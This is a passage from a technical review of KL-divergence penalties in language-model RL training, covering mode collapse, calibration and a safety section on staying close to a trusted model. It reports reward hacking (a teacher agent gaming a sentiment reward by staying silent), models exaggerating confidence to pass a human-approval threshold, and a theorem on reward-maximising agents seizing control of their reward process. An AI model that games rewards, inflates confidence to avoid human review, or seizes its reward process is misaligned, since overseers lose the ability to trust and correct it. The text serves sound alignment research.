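A common indirect measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

Suppose a model solves every problem in a set half the time. Its accuracy on a single attempt is 50%, and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training makes it solve half of the problems every time and the rest never, its single-attempt accuracy is still 50%, but its pass@8 falls to 50%. On each problem, the model now always reaches an outcome it used to reach half the time, and the KL divergence from the original model can be as little as log 2, or 0.69 nats.

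A model that always gives the same correct answer has a perfect pass@k, so a separate measure is needed for problems with several good answers. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of such problems, called ModeBench, in which a program checks each response and identifies which solution it gives. Their measure, pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), is the probability that two correct responses to the same prompt give different solutions:

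PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct responses that give solution c. PCMD is 0 if all correct responses give the same solution and 0.875 if they are split evenly among eight. The effective number of solutions is 1/(1 − PCMD), which is eight in the second case. The formula uses only correct responses, so PCMD measures variety separately from accuracy.

A model can be accurate and still give answers with little diversity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 correct responses out of 1,024 on a set of 128 graph-colouring problems, but its eight responses to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Over the benchmark's first three difficulty levels, the frontier models that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with an average PCMD of 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but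 answered only 27.3% of its prompts.

### The price of a collapse

Suppose the reference policy gives each of eight good answers probability 1/8, and the trained policy always gives the same one. The trained policy's reverse KL from the reference is then log 8, or 2.08 nats. Picking the best of 21 samples produces about the same KL. If the answers are 1,000 tokens long, losing the other seven adds only 0.002 nats per token, about a tenth of the smallest drift in the DPO runs described at the start, which their developers considered mild.

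If a model drops some answers and keeps the rest in the same proportions, its KL from the reference depends only on the total probability the reference gives to the remaining answers. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, also derives this rule. For example, if the reference gives its most likely answer 90% of the time, dropping all the others produces a KL of 0.105 nats, whether there was one other answer or a thousand.

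Making the answers more varied can take more KL than narrowing them. If the reference gives one good answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, a policy that gives each half the time has a reverse KL of 0.51 nats. That is nearly five times the KL of a policy that always gives the more common answer. A developer who picked the policy with the lower KL would therefore pick the one with no diversity.

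Forward KL rises much more than reverse KL when a model loses answers. In the example with eight answers, suppose the trained policy has a combined 1% chance of giving one of the other seven. The reverse KL is then 2.00 nats and the forward KL is 3.65. If that chance shrinks to 0.01%, the reverse KL rises only to 2.08 nats, but the forward KL rises to 7.68, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

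However, forward KL barely rises when a model starts producing new kinds of answers. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulated a policy that moved 5% of its probability to a region six standard deviations from the centre of the reference distribution. On top of a small harmless drift, this added 0.70 nats to the reverse KL but only 0.05 to the forward KL. Moving the new region further away raised the reverse KL and left the forward KL flat. A developer worried about both lost answers and new kinds of misbehaviour would have to track both forward and reverse KL.

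### What the penalty asks for

These examples show which policies fit within a small KL, but a KL penalty also determines which policy training aims for. GX-Chen and colleagues study this by taking the formula for the best penalised policy and dividing its value for one answer by its value for another:

π_opt(y₁) / π_opt(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β]

Two answers with equal rewards, such as any two correct answers in most RLVR, keep at every β the same odds relative to each other as in the reference policy, just as hacks and correct answers do. If one correct answer was one-ninth as likely as another under the reference policy, it stays one-ninth as likely.

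When β is small, a small difference in reward greatly changes the odds between two answers. At a β of 0.01, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e⁵, or about 148. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the same gap multiplies them by about 5 × 10²¹. Reward models rarely give two good answers exactly the same score, so a weak penalty can leave one answer with nearly all the probability even if people would find the two equally good.

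*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every response the reference can produce keeps a probability above zero. The mathematics is correct, but in practice a model would never write an answer with a probability of one in 5 × 10²¹.

A stronger penalty does not always produce more diversity either. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two good answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference makes the lower-scoring one about 6.7 times as likely as the other. The formula gives these odds:

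| β | Odds of the lower-scoring answer to the higher-scoring one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.132 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 11 billion |

The trained policies switched preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1, as predicted. Diversity peaks at one value of β and falls on either side, so raising the penalty can increase or reduce diversity. The best value also differs for each pair of answers, so no single β can balance them all.

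GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks one good answer z that the reference finds likely and gives every other answer y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The bonus exactly cancels the reference policy's preference among good answers, so the optimal policy under the KL penalty makes them all equally likely. The paper shows that this amounts to relaxing the penalty for good answers that the reference rarely gives. In the 90–10 example, the method would preserve both answers by splitting probability evenly between them, which increases the KL.

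On open-ended chat prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 4.01 functionally different responses before training and 3.96 after GRPO. With MARA, it gave 4.14 under a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 under a forward one. The standard errors are about 0.25, so the improvement with MARA is suggestive at most. A diversity measure based on differences in meaning fell below its starting level under every method.

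### The dispute over direction

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the loss of diversity in RLVR largely on reverse KL. Their argument starts from a standard example in statistics, fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, because reverse KL penalises placing probability in the empty space between them. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks, because forward KL penalises missing any part of the target. Reverse KL is therefore called mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. Li and colleagues expect a reverse KL penalty to narrow a language model's answers in the same way, and a forward KL or JS penalty to keep them varied.

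Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same distinction. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that mode-seeking divergences often perform better in policy learning and proposes making DPO more mode-seeking. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) agrees with Li and colleagues but compares probabilities only within groups of responses that the current policy has just written. This avoids the difficulty of sampling from the ideal policy, but it doesn't directly restore answers that the model has stopped writing.

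GX-Chen and colleagues object that the bell-curve example depends on a model too simple to match its target. A model flexible enough to match a target with two peaks will do so under either direction of KL. They also point out that a penalty measures divergence from the reference policy, whereas the bell-curve example concerns divergence from the target. Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one changes the target itself, to

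π_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, so in RLVR the ideal policy under a forward KL penalty favours common correct answers over rare ones just as much.

They conclude that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the reward matter more than the direction of the KL. But under their own formula, direction still matters considerably when rewards differ. Suppose the reference finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards are 1 and 0.95. At a β of 0.01, the best policy's odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer are 148 to 1 with reverse KL and about 10 to 1 with forward KL. At 0.001, they are 5 × 10²¹ to 1 with reverse KL and about 100 to 1 with forward KL. One answer comes to dominate under both penalties as β falls, but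 far faster under reverse KL.

### Testing the case against reverse KL

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL, using the Bird dataset. They tested it on new Bird problems, on another SQL dataset, Spider, and on mathematics, which this training did not cover. The table gives percentages of problems solved. The mathematics column averages six tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

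| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL penalty | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS penalty | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Models trained with a reverse KL penalty or with none solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. Models trained with forward KL or JS did better on Spider and stayed at about their original level in mathematics.

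The table does not show that reverse KL caused the loss. On Spider, GRPO without a penalty lost just as much. On Bird, reverse KL preserved more pass@16 than no penalty did, and about as much as forward KL. Only the mathematics results suggest that reverse KL did harm. Some of that difference comes from tiny tests, including one of 30 problems where the two models were three problems apart, but reverse KL also scored 8 points lower on a larger set of olympiad problems. When the team trained a Qwen model directly on mathematics, its average pass@k was 67.7% with no penalty, 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward KL.

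These runs also differed in more than the direction of KL. For the forward KL runs, Li and colleagues first collected the original model's correct answers to problems it solved in at least six of eight attempts. Training then rewarded the model for keeping those answers likely, with no penalty on the harder problems. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of experience replay, in which a model keeps training on what it already does well. The reverse KL runs did not train on stored answers, so the benefit might come from the replay rather than the direction of KL.

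The JS result in the table also used a higher penalty coefficient than the reverse KL run (0.2 versus 0.01). With JS at 0.01, pass@8 on Spider was 79.1%, practically the same as the 79.0% for reverse KL, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' emphasis on the strength of the penalty. But Li and colleagues could not simply have raised the reverse KL coefficient to 0.2, because they found that values above 0.02 held back learning. Restricting the penalty to problems the model had already mastered made a high coefficient workable.

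More practice preserved more diversity but eventually reduced single-attempt accuracy. When the team used the whole dataset for both practice and ordinary RL, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, lower than with plain GRPO.

### Why training collapses further than it should

When correct answers earn equal rewards, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward keeps the reference model's odds between them, but trained models often end up far less diverse than this optimum. Li and colleagues built a model that wrote SQL in five styles, and after GRPO with a reverse KL penalty it used mostly one. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. Across penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting a single number, usually 1,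 which the original model already preferred. The optimal policy would do this only if the original model's preference was already extreme.

The way training reaches the optimum offers a better explanation. In a model with one adjustable score per answer, small steps along the gradient of the average reward change the log-odds between two correct answers at the rate

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − accuracy)

where p₁ and p₂ are their current probabilities. Whichever answer is ahead pulls further ahead until the model stops making mistakes. This is why, in the three-answer example in the discussion of forgetting, odds of 3 to 1 between the correct answers grew to 24 to 1. Sampling makes the problem worse, as d'Aliberti and colleagues point out, because a solution that has become rare seldom appears among the responses that the model learns from.

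A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards those of the reference, but only weakly when β is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. The paper instead proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which makes the rewards for rare outcomes larger.

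Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds a cause of narrowing that would remain even if training worked perfectly. As β approaches zero, the best penalised policy approaches the reference restricted to its correct answers, which keeps all their variety. A real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, which leaves only imperfect policies to choose from. In his example, three of five possible outputs are correct, and together they make up half of the base model's responses. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the original proportions among the correct outputs, while another is correct 98% of the time but gives one output 88% of the probability.

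The penalised objective prefers the narrow policy whenever β is below about 0.064, because the five points of accuracy it gains outweigh the penalty on its additional 0.78 nats of reverse KL (1.22 nats, against 0.44 for the broad policy). Unlike in the 90–10 example, KL ranks the two policies correctly by diversity, but at these values of β the penalty is too weak to change the choice. The mode-seeking argument also regains some force here, since it applies when a model cannot match its target.

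The usual penalty in GRPO adds an estimate of the KL at each token to the training loss. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that this ignores how an early token changes the KL at later tokens. They added the missing term, still using reverse KL. In their main test with a large model, this raised pass@16 on mathematics compared with the usual penalties. The model also kept a more even spread of probabilities and drifted less from the reference.

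GX-Chen and colleagues note, moreover, that GRPO may have been estimating forward KL by accident. With fresh samples, the gradient of its standard per-token estimate is

(1 − π_ref/π) ∇ log π

When averaged over tokens sampled from the model, this equals −Σ π_ref ∇ log π, the gradient of the forward KL at that token. An experiment that adds this standard penalty under the name reverse KL may therefore be testing something closer to forward KL. Results from penalties implemented in different ways can't show which direction of KL is better for diversity.

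### Varying the strength of the penalty

The most direct evidence on penalty strength comes from d'Aliberti and colleagues. They first confirmed that RLVR narrows the range of a model's correct answers. Training Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each of five tasks lowered PCMD in 14 of the 15 cases. In a Python task, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward.

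They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and compared the results with their own replay method. The method stores one example of each correct solution the model finds during training and trains on all of them equally often, no matter how many times the model found each one. Two tasks gave very different results at the strongest penalty. In PantryPlan the model chooses ingredients that meet a set of nutritional limits, and in MathIR it chooses a sequence of steps that solves an equation.

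| Task and method | PCMD | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL coefficient 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR, KL coefficient 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

In PantryPlan, the KL penalty did better than replay on both measures. Its PCMD corresponds to about 14 equally common solutions, compared with just over two for replay. The original model had a PCMD of 0.91 on this task, so staying close to it was enough to preserve a wide range of answers. In MathIR, both methods left the model with little more than one solution per problem, and the strong KL penalty also kept it from solving most of the problems. In the graph-colouring task, no KL coefficient matched replay's combination of diversity and correctness.

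The formula for the best penalised policy shows how a strong penalty can produce a result like the one in MathIR. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 0.3, training can multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by at most e^(1/0.3), or about 28. If the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the best penalised policy solves it about 2.7% of the time, which gives a pass@8 of only 20%. If the original model solves a problem half the time, the same penalty allows an accuracy of about 97%. A β that preserves diversity on problems the original model already solves often can therefore keep it from learning to solve the ones it rarely gets right.

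## Calibration: confidence that shifts within a small KL budget

When training narrows the range of answers a model gives, it also changes the model's confidence, because the answers that remain become more probable. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. People rely on calibration when they decide which answers to check.

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

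ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here N is the number of answers and n_m is the number in bin m. An ECE of 0.25 means that confidence is off by 25 percentage points on average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that a model can bring it close to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), does not have this loophole. Researchers measure confidence in several ways, including the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question, the agreement between repeated answers, and a percentage the model states in words.

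### Breaking calibration with 0.19 nats

Suppose a model answers a large set of two-option questions. The reference policy always gives answer A 70% probability, and A is right on 70% of the questions, so the reference is perfectly calibrated. If A's reward is 2β higher than the other answer's, the best penalised policy multiplies A's odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises A's probability to 94.5%. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model's confidence is about 25 percentage points too high. The reverse KL is 0.19 nats.

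An ordinary reward for correct answers can create this advantage. If the model cannot tell which questions are the exceptions, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The difference of 0.4 equals 2β when β is 0.2. When β is 0.04, it equals 10β, and the model chooses A more than 99.99% of the time. Even a policy that never chose B would have a KL of log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, so a budget of 1 nat would not limit overconfidence on these questions.

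Training also raises the share of sampled answers that are right, from 58% under the reference policy to 68% under the trained policy. A developer who tracked only accuracy and KL would see a ten-point gain in accuracy and a KL divergence of 0.19 nats.

A much larger KL can leave ECE unchanged. Suppose a model answers four-option questions with 97% confidence, is right 97% of the time, and splits the remaining 3% evenly among the other options. If training makes it guess uniformly at random, its confidence and accuracy both fall to 25%. The reverse KL is about 2.1 nats, but ECE is zero before and after.

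### What rescaling can repair

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report documented how RLHF affected calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that post-training can harm calibration while improving accuracy. They also reviewed public reports on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to repair the calibration of four open models that had gone through RLHF or DPO. One was temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds between answers by a constant T, chosen to minimise ECE on separate questions. The other was fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. The table gives ECE on new questions from the same sources.

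| Model | After alignment | With temperature scaling | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the error. It cannot change which answer a model ranks first, so accuracy stayed the same. Fine-tuning removed more of the error and slightly raised accuracy, and the models' win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, changed by less than 1.5 points. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, and the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so these figures do not show how common the problem is.

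They attribute the overconfidence to preference training. A model trained on pairs of responses tends to favour the preferred one by a wider margin than people do. This carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

The worked example shows why a single rescaling can repair much of this damage. Training raised the log-odds of A from 0.85 to 2.85, so dividing by T = 3.36 restores the original 70%. On questions where the reference is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, training with the same correctness reward and β = 0.2 raises confidence to 99.8%. The same T lowers it to 86%, which is four points too low.

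KL and expected calibration error (ECE) need not move together. KL compares the trained policy with the reference, regardless of which answers are correct, while ECE compares a single policy's confidence with its accuracy. KL increases both when the policy becomes more confident in general and when it replaces correct answers with wrong ones. A developer can largely reverse the first change by adjusting one constant, the temperature, but no temperature can reverse the second.

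### Training with and without a penalty

A KL penalty can still protect calibration in practice. *CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics using GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, either with no penalty or with a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.04. It then measured ECE on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, by sampling ten answers to each question and using the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The mathematics columns give the percentage of problems solved within four attempts.

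| Model and algorithm | ECE, no penalty | ECE, KL penalty | Mathematics, no penalty | Mathematics, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 0.210 | 0.125 | 61.0 | 51.0 |
| 3B, DAPO | 0.240 | 0.129 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| 3B, GSPO | 0.260 | 0.131 | 70.1 | 59.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.145 | 0.095 | 72.4 | 60.2 |
| 7B, DAPO | 0.151 | 0.090 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| 7B, GSPO | 0.149 | 0.088 | 79.8 | 67.3 |

Before training, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.102 for the smaller model and 0.089 for the larger one. The penalty kept it within 0.03 of those levels, but the penalised models scored 9 to 12.5 percentage points lower on mathematics problems.

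In all six unpenalised runs, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by more than ECE rose, so forgetting alone could explain the higher ECE, even if confidence had not risen. But Li and colleagues also found that the smaller model's token probabilities became far more concentrated during GRPO training without a penalty, so forgetting and rising confidence probably both contributed.

Calibration can also fail in the opposite direction. When the team trained the smaller model only by lowering the probability of incorrect responses, the team found that it became too unsure of answers it got right, and its ECE rose to 0.242. Only reinforcing correct responses made the model overconfident, with an ECE of 0.19.

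They then tried a looser penalty, which compares the policy with a mixture of 80% itself and 20% the reference. No token can add more than log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, to this penalty, however unlikely it is under the reference. With GRPO on the smaller model, this raised the mathematics score from 51.0% to 60.0%, while ECE rose only from 0.125 to 0.132. The looser penalty probably let the policy move further from the reference, which suggests that much of the movement the ordinary penalty prevented was harmless to calibration.

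In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by RLVR with GRPO and tracked its confidence on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. ECE can fall simply because accuracy improves, so they also calculated a version that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This version rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was already present before RLVR.

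In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration. The model was trained using GRPO, with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and rewarded for sounding certain and for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompts. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ECE went from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.38). The KL penalty may have preserved calibration, but there was no run without it for comparison. The original model also corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, which suggests that it already resisted this kind of training.

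Comparisons of several penalty strengths are rarer. *Where to Look* (2026) compares two for an agent that explores a scene and must decide when to stop. The paper's measure of stopping errors rose from 2.4% before RL to 10.9% at β = 0.05 and 23.5% at β = 0.01. The agent's success rate fell from 24.8% to 15.0% and 9.4%, respectively, so the errors may reflect a general loss of skill.

These results support using a penalty but do not show how well KL predicts calibration error. Testing that would require plotting calibration error against measured KL rather than β, as Gao and colleagues plotted reward against KL. Such evidence appears to be missing.

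### Equal KL, unequal calibration

Best-of-n is a partial substitute, because its KL formula depends only on the number of samples. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, had Qwen-2.5-7B generate 32 responses to each of 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They computed each response's confidence from its token probabilities and selected one response per task. For 32 samples, the formula gives a KL of 2.5 nats.

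Selecting the response with the best Brier score cut the average score from about 0.55 to 0.27, where lower is better. When the rule also gave a large bonus to responses whose confidence cleared an approval threshold, the average was about 0.39, which is 41% worse than without the bonus. Both rules used the correct answers, which a deployed system would not have, and the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Even so, the score depended heavily on what the rule rewarded, at the same nominal KL.

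Suppose a system lets a model act without human approval only when its reported confidence reaches a threshold. Lovén and colleagues prove that such a system can reward exaggeration even if training also rewards calibration. For example, a model with a 60% chance of success might need to report 70% to reach the threshold. Exaggerating by ten points raises its expected Brier penalty by 0.1², or 0.01, so the model gains by exaggerating if the bonus for reaching the threshold is worth more than 1% of the weight on calibration. They add that the KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the policy diverges from the reference but doesn't constrain how accurate its confidence reports are.

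The same overconfidence can also produce very different KL depending on how the model expresses it. Moving the probability of A from 70% to 94.5% gives a KL of 0.19 nats. If the model instead states its confidence in words, and the reference says "95%" in one answer out of 20, always saying "95%" gives a KL of log 20, or 3.0 nats. A KL budget that prevents exaggerated statements may therefore still allow a large shift in the probabilities behind the answers.

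### Fixed and moving references

If the reference is calibrated and stays fixed, a small enough KL should limit the damage to calibration. For example, to keep 70% confidence from rising above 75%, the KL on those questions must stay below about 0.006 nats. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that the divergence between two policies bounds the difference in their ECE.

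Such a bound needs some restriction on how training changes confidence, because ECE can jump after a tiny change. Suppose the reference is 70% confident on every question but is right on 90% of the history questions and 50% of the science questions, with equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero. If training lowers its confidence to 69.9% on history and raises it to 70.1% on science, the two subjects fall into separate bins, and ECE jumps to about 0.20, although the KL is only about 0.000002 nats. The reference was already underconfident on history and overconfident on science, but these errors cancelled when all the questions shared a bin. The Brier score hardly moves, so it is a better measure to compare with a very small KL.

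The protection disappears if a developer replaces the reference after each round with the newly trained model. If A keeps its reward advantage of 2β in every round, each round adds 2 to the log-odds of A.

| Round | Confidence in A | KL from the previous model (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 99.2% | 0.033 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.005 | 0.349 |

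The KL the developer sees shrinks towards zero as the model approaches complete certainty. With a fixed reference and the same β, the best policy would stay at 94.5% confidence however many rounds followed. The fixed reference therefore stops the drift in this example, but only after confidence is 25 points too high.

A fixed reference also helps only if it is well calibrated. If training starts from a model that gives A 94.5% when A is right 70% of the time, lowering its confidence to 70% takes 0.30 nats, more than the opposite shift, and a KL penalty discourages this correction. Before RLVR, every model that Ma and colleagues tested on competition mathematics had an ECE above 0.3. Their method has the model state its confidence after its reasoning and trains that statement with a separate reward, based partly on how often a group of its answers to the same question is correct. Qwen3-8B's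 average ECE on five mathematics tests fell from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary GRPO.

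## Safety: what a small KL from a trusted model guarantees

Developers hope that a model which stays close to one they trust will behave about as safely. This hope has some basis, because reverse KL heavily penalises doing often what the trusted model almost never does, and a finite KL rules out anything the trusted model never does. Other limits, such as a cap on total variation, are weaker. Under a cap of 0.01, an agent could put 1% of its probability on the highest-scoring action, however catastrophic, even if the trusted model never takes it.

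*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) accepts this case for KL but identifies a gap in how developers apply it. A language model's reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, not a trusted agent, and a new policy can stay close to that model without staying close to the people it imitates.

### Why an imitator is a weak reference

An imitator learns by minimising the forward KL, KL(trusted || imitator), which hardly penalises giving a little probability to actions people would never take. A cap on KL(agent || imitator) then limits the agent. Adding the two KLs does not bound KL(agent || trusted), because KL does not obey the triangle inequality.

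Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain harmful action, and the imitator takes it once in 200 times. The KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the person. If the agent is allowed a KL of up to 5.3 nats (log 200) from the imitator, it can take the harmful action every time.

A careful imitator must give some probability to such actions in unfamiliar situations, because its data cannot rule them out. Cohen and colleagues prove a result about this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. The predictor treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data, gives a program of length ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), and averages the programs' predictions by weight.

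In the theorem, people take the first actions and an agent then takes over. Let ξ be the imitator, U the agent's utility function (for example, the sum of its rewards), h the history so far, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. For any utility v below the best attainable, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π || ξ) ≤ [K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)) + d] log 2

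Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, ξ(h) is the probability that the predictor gave to the history, and d is a small constant. The KL covers all the agent's remaining actions. (The paper divides by log 2, but its proof supports multiplying, which gives a bound about half as large.)

The proof takes any program that predicts the trusted people and builds a variant that is Δ bits longer. The variant makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the people will start to maximise U. Since E had never happened before, the data fit both programs equally well, so the variant still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to people starting to maximise U after E. An agent that behaves this way has a log-ratio of at most Δ log 2.

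If Δ is 100 bits, the KL divergence is at most about 69 nats over the rest of the agent's existence. In the DPO runs described at the start, the divergence could exceed that in a single answer of 1,000 tokens. The danger is that maximising reward may require taking control of the process that assigns it, as it does for the agent Cohen and colleagues consider.

More training data barely helps. Its main effect on the bound is that simple events have already happened, so the next new event takes longer to describe. But the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

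No real system performs Solomonoff induction, and the theorem proves only that a bad policy exists, not that training would find it. The theorem also matters little at small KL budgets, because 10 nats is about 14 bits, too few to encode almost any useful program.

### An experiment with 10 and 20 nats

Cohen and colleagues tested budgets of this size on a language model. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without instruction training, wrote the student's side of a teacher-student conversation. An RL agent wrote the teacher's side, with Mixtral as its reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier gave the agent a reward from 0 to 1 according to how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

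An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because the agent either found a high-reward strategy that made the penalty negligible or never learned anything. The team therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

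With 20 nats of KL, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and short turns leave room for more replies. The agent used most of its KL in the first few turns. Once the transcript showed a silent teacher, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. The 10-nat agents moved towards the same strategy but could not always sustain it. As judge, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time.

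Ten nats corresponds to a rarity of one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence even that often in real conversations. If they are right, the agents moved further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour, as the theory predicts.

Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total KL. The experiment shows that an optimiser can use a modest KL budget to push an imitator into a simple pattern that then sustains itself. An unhelpful teacher is a mild failure, though, and the experiment did not test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple.

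### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the replacement. It keeps a set of explanations that are plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation predicts that a person will continue 90% of the time and stop 10%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator then continues with probability 60% and stops with probability 10%. The remaining 30% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

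If the set is wide enough, the true description of the trusted person very probably stays in it forever. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the person would, so

KL(agent || imitator) ≥ KL(agent || person)

and any budget that holds for the imitator also holds for the person. An action that the person would never take has probability zero. The guarantee is still only a KL guarantee, however. Behaviour that the trusted person shows once in a million times can become common within 10 nats, as the example at the start showed.

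The method also needs people to be available to answer requests for help. Earlier work by Cohen proved that if the probability of asking for help at each step is cubed and added up over all time, the total is finite. The probability could therefore fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

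### Where in a response the KL lies

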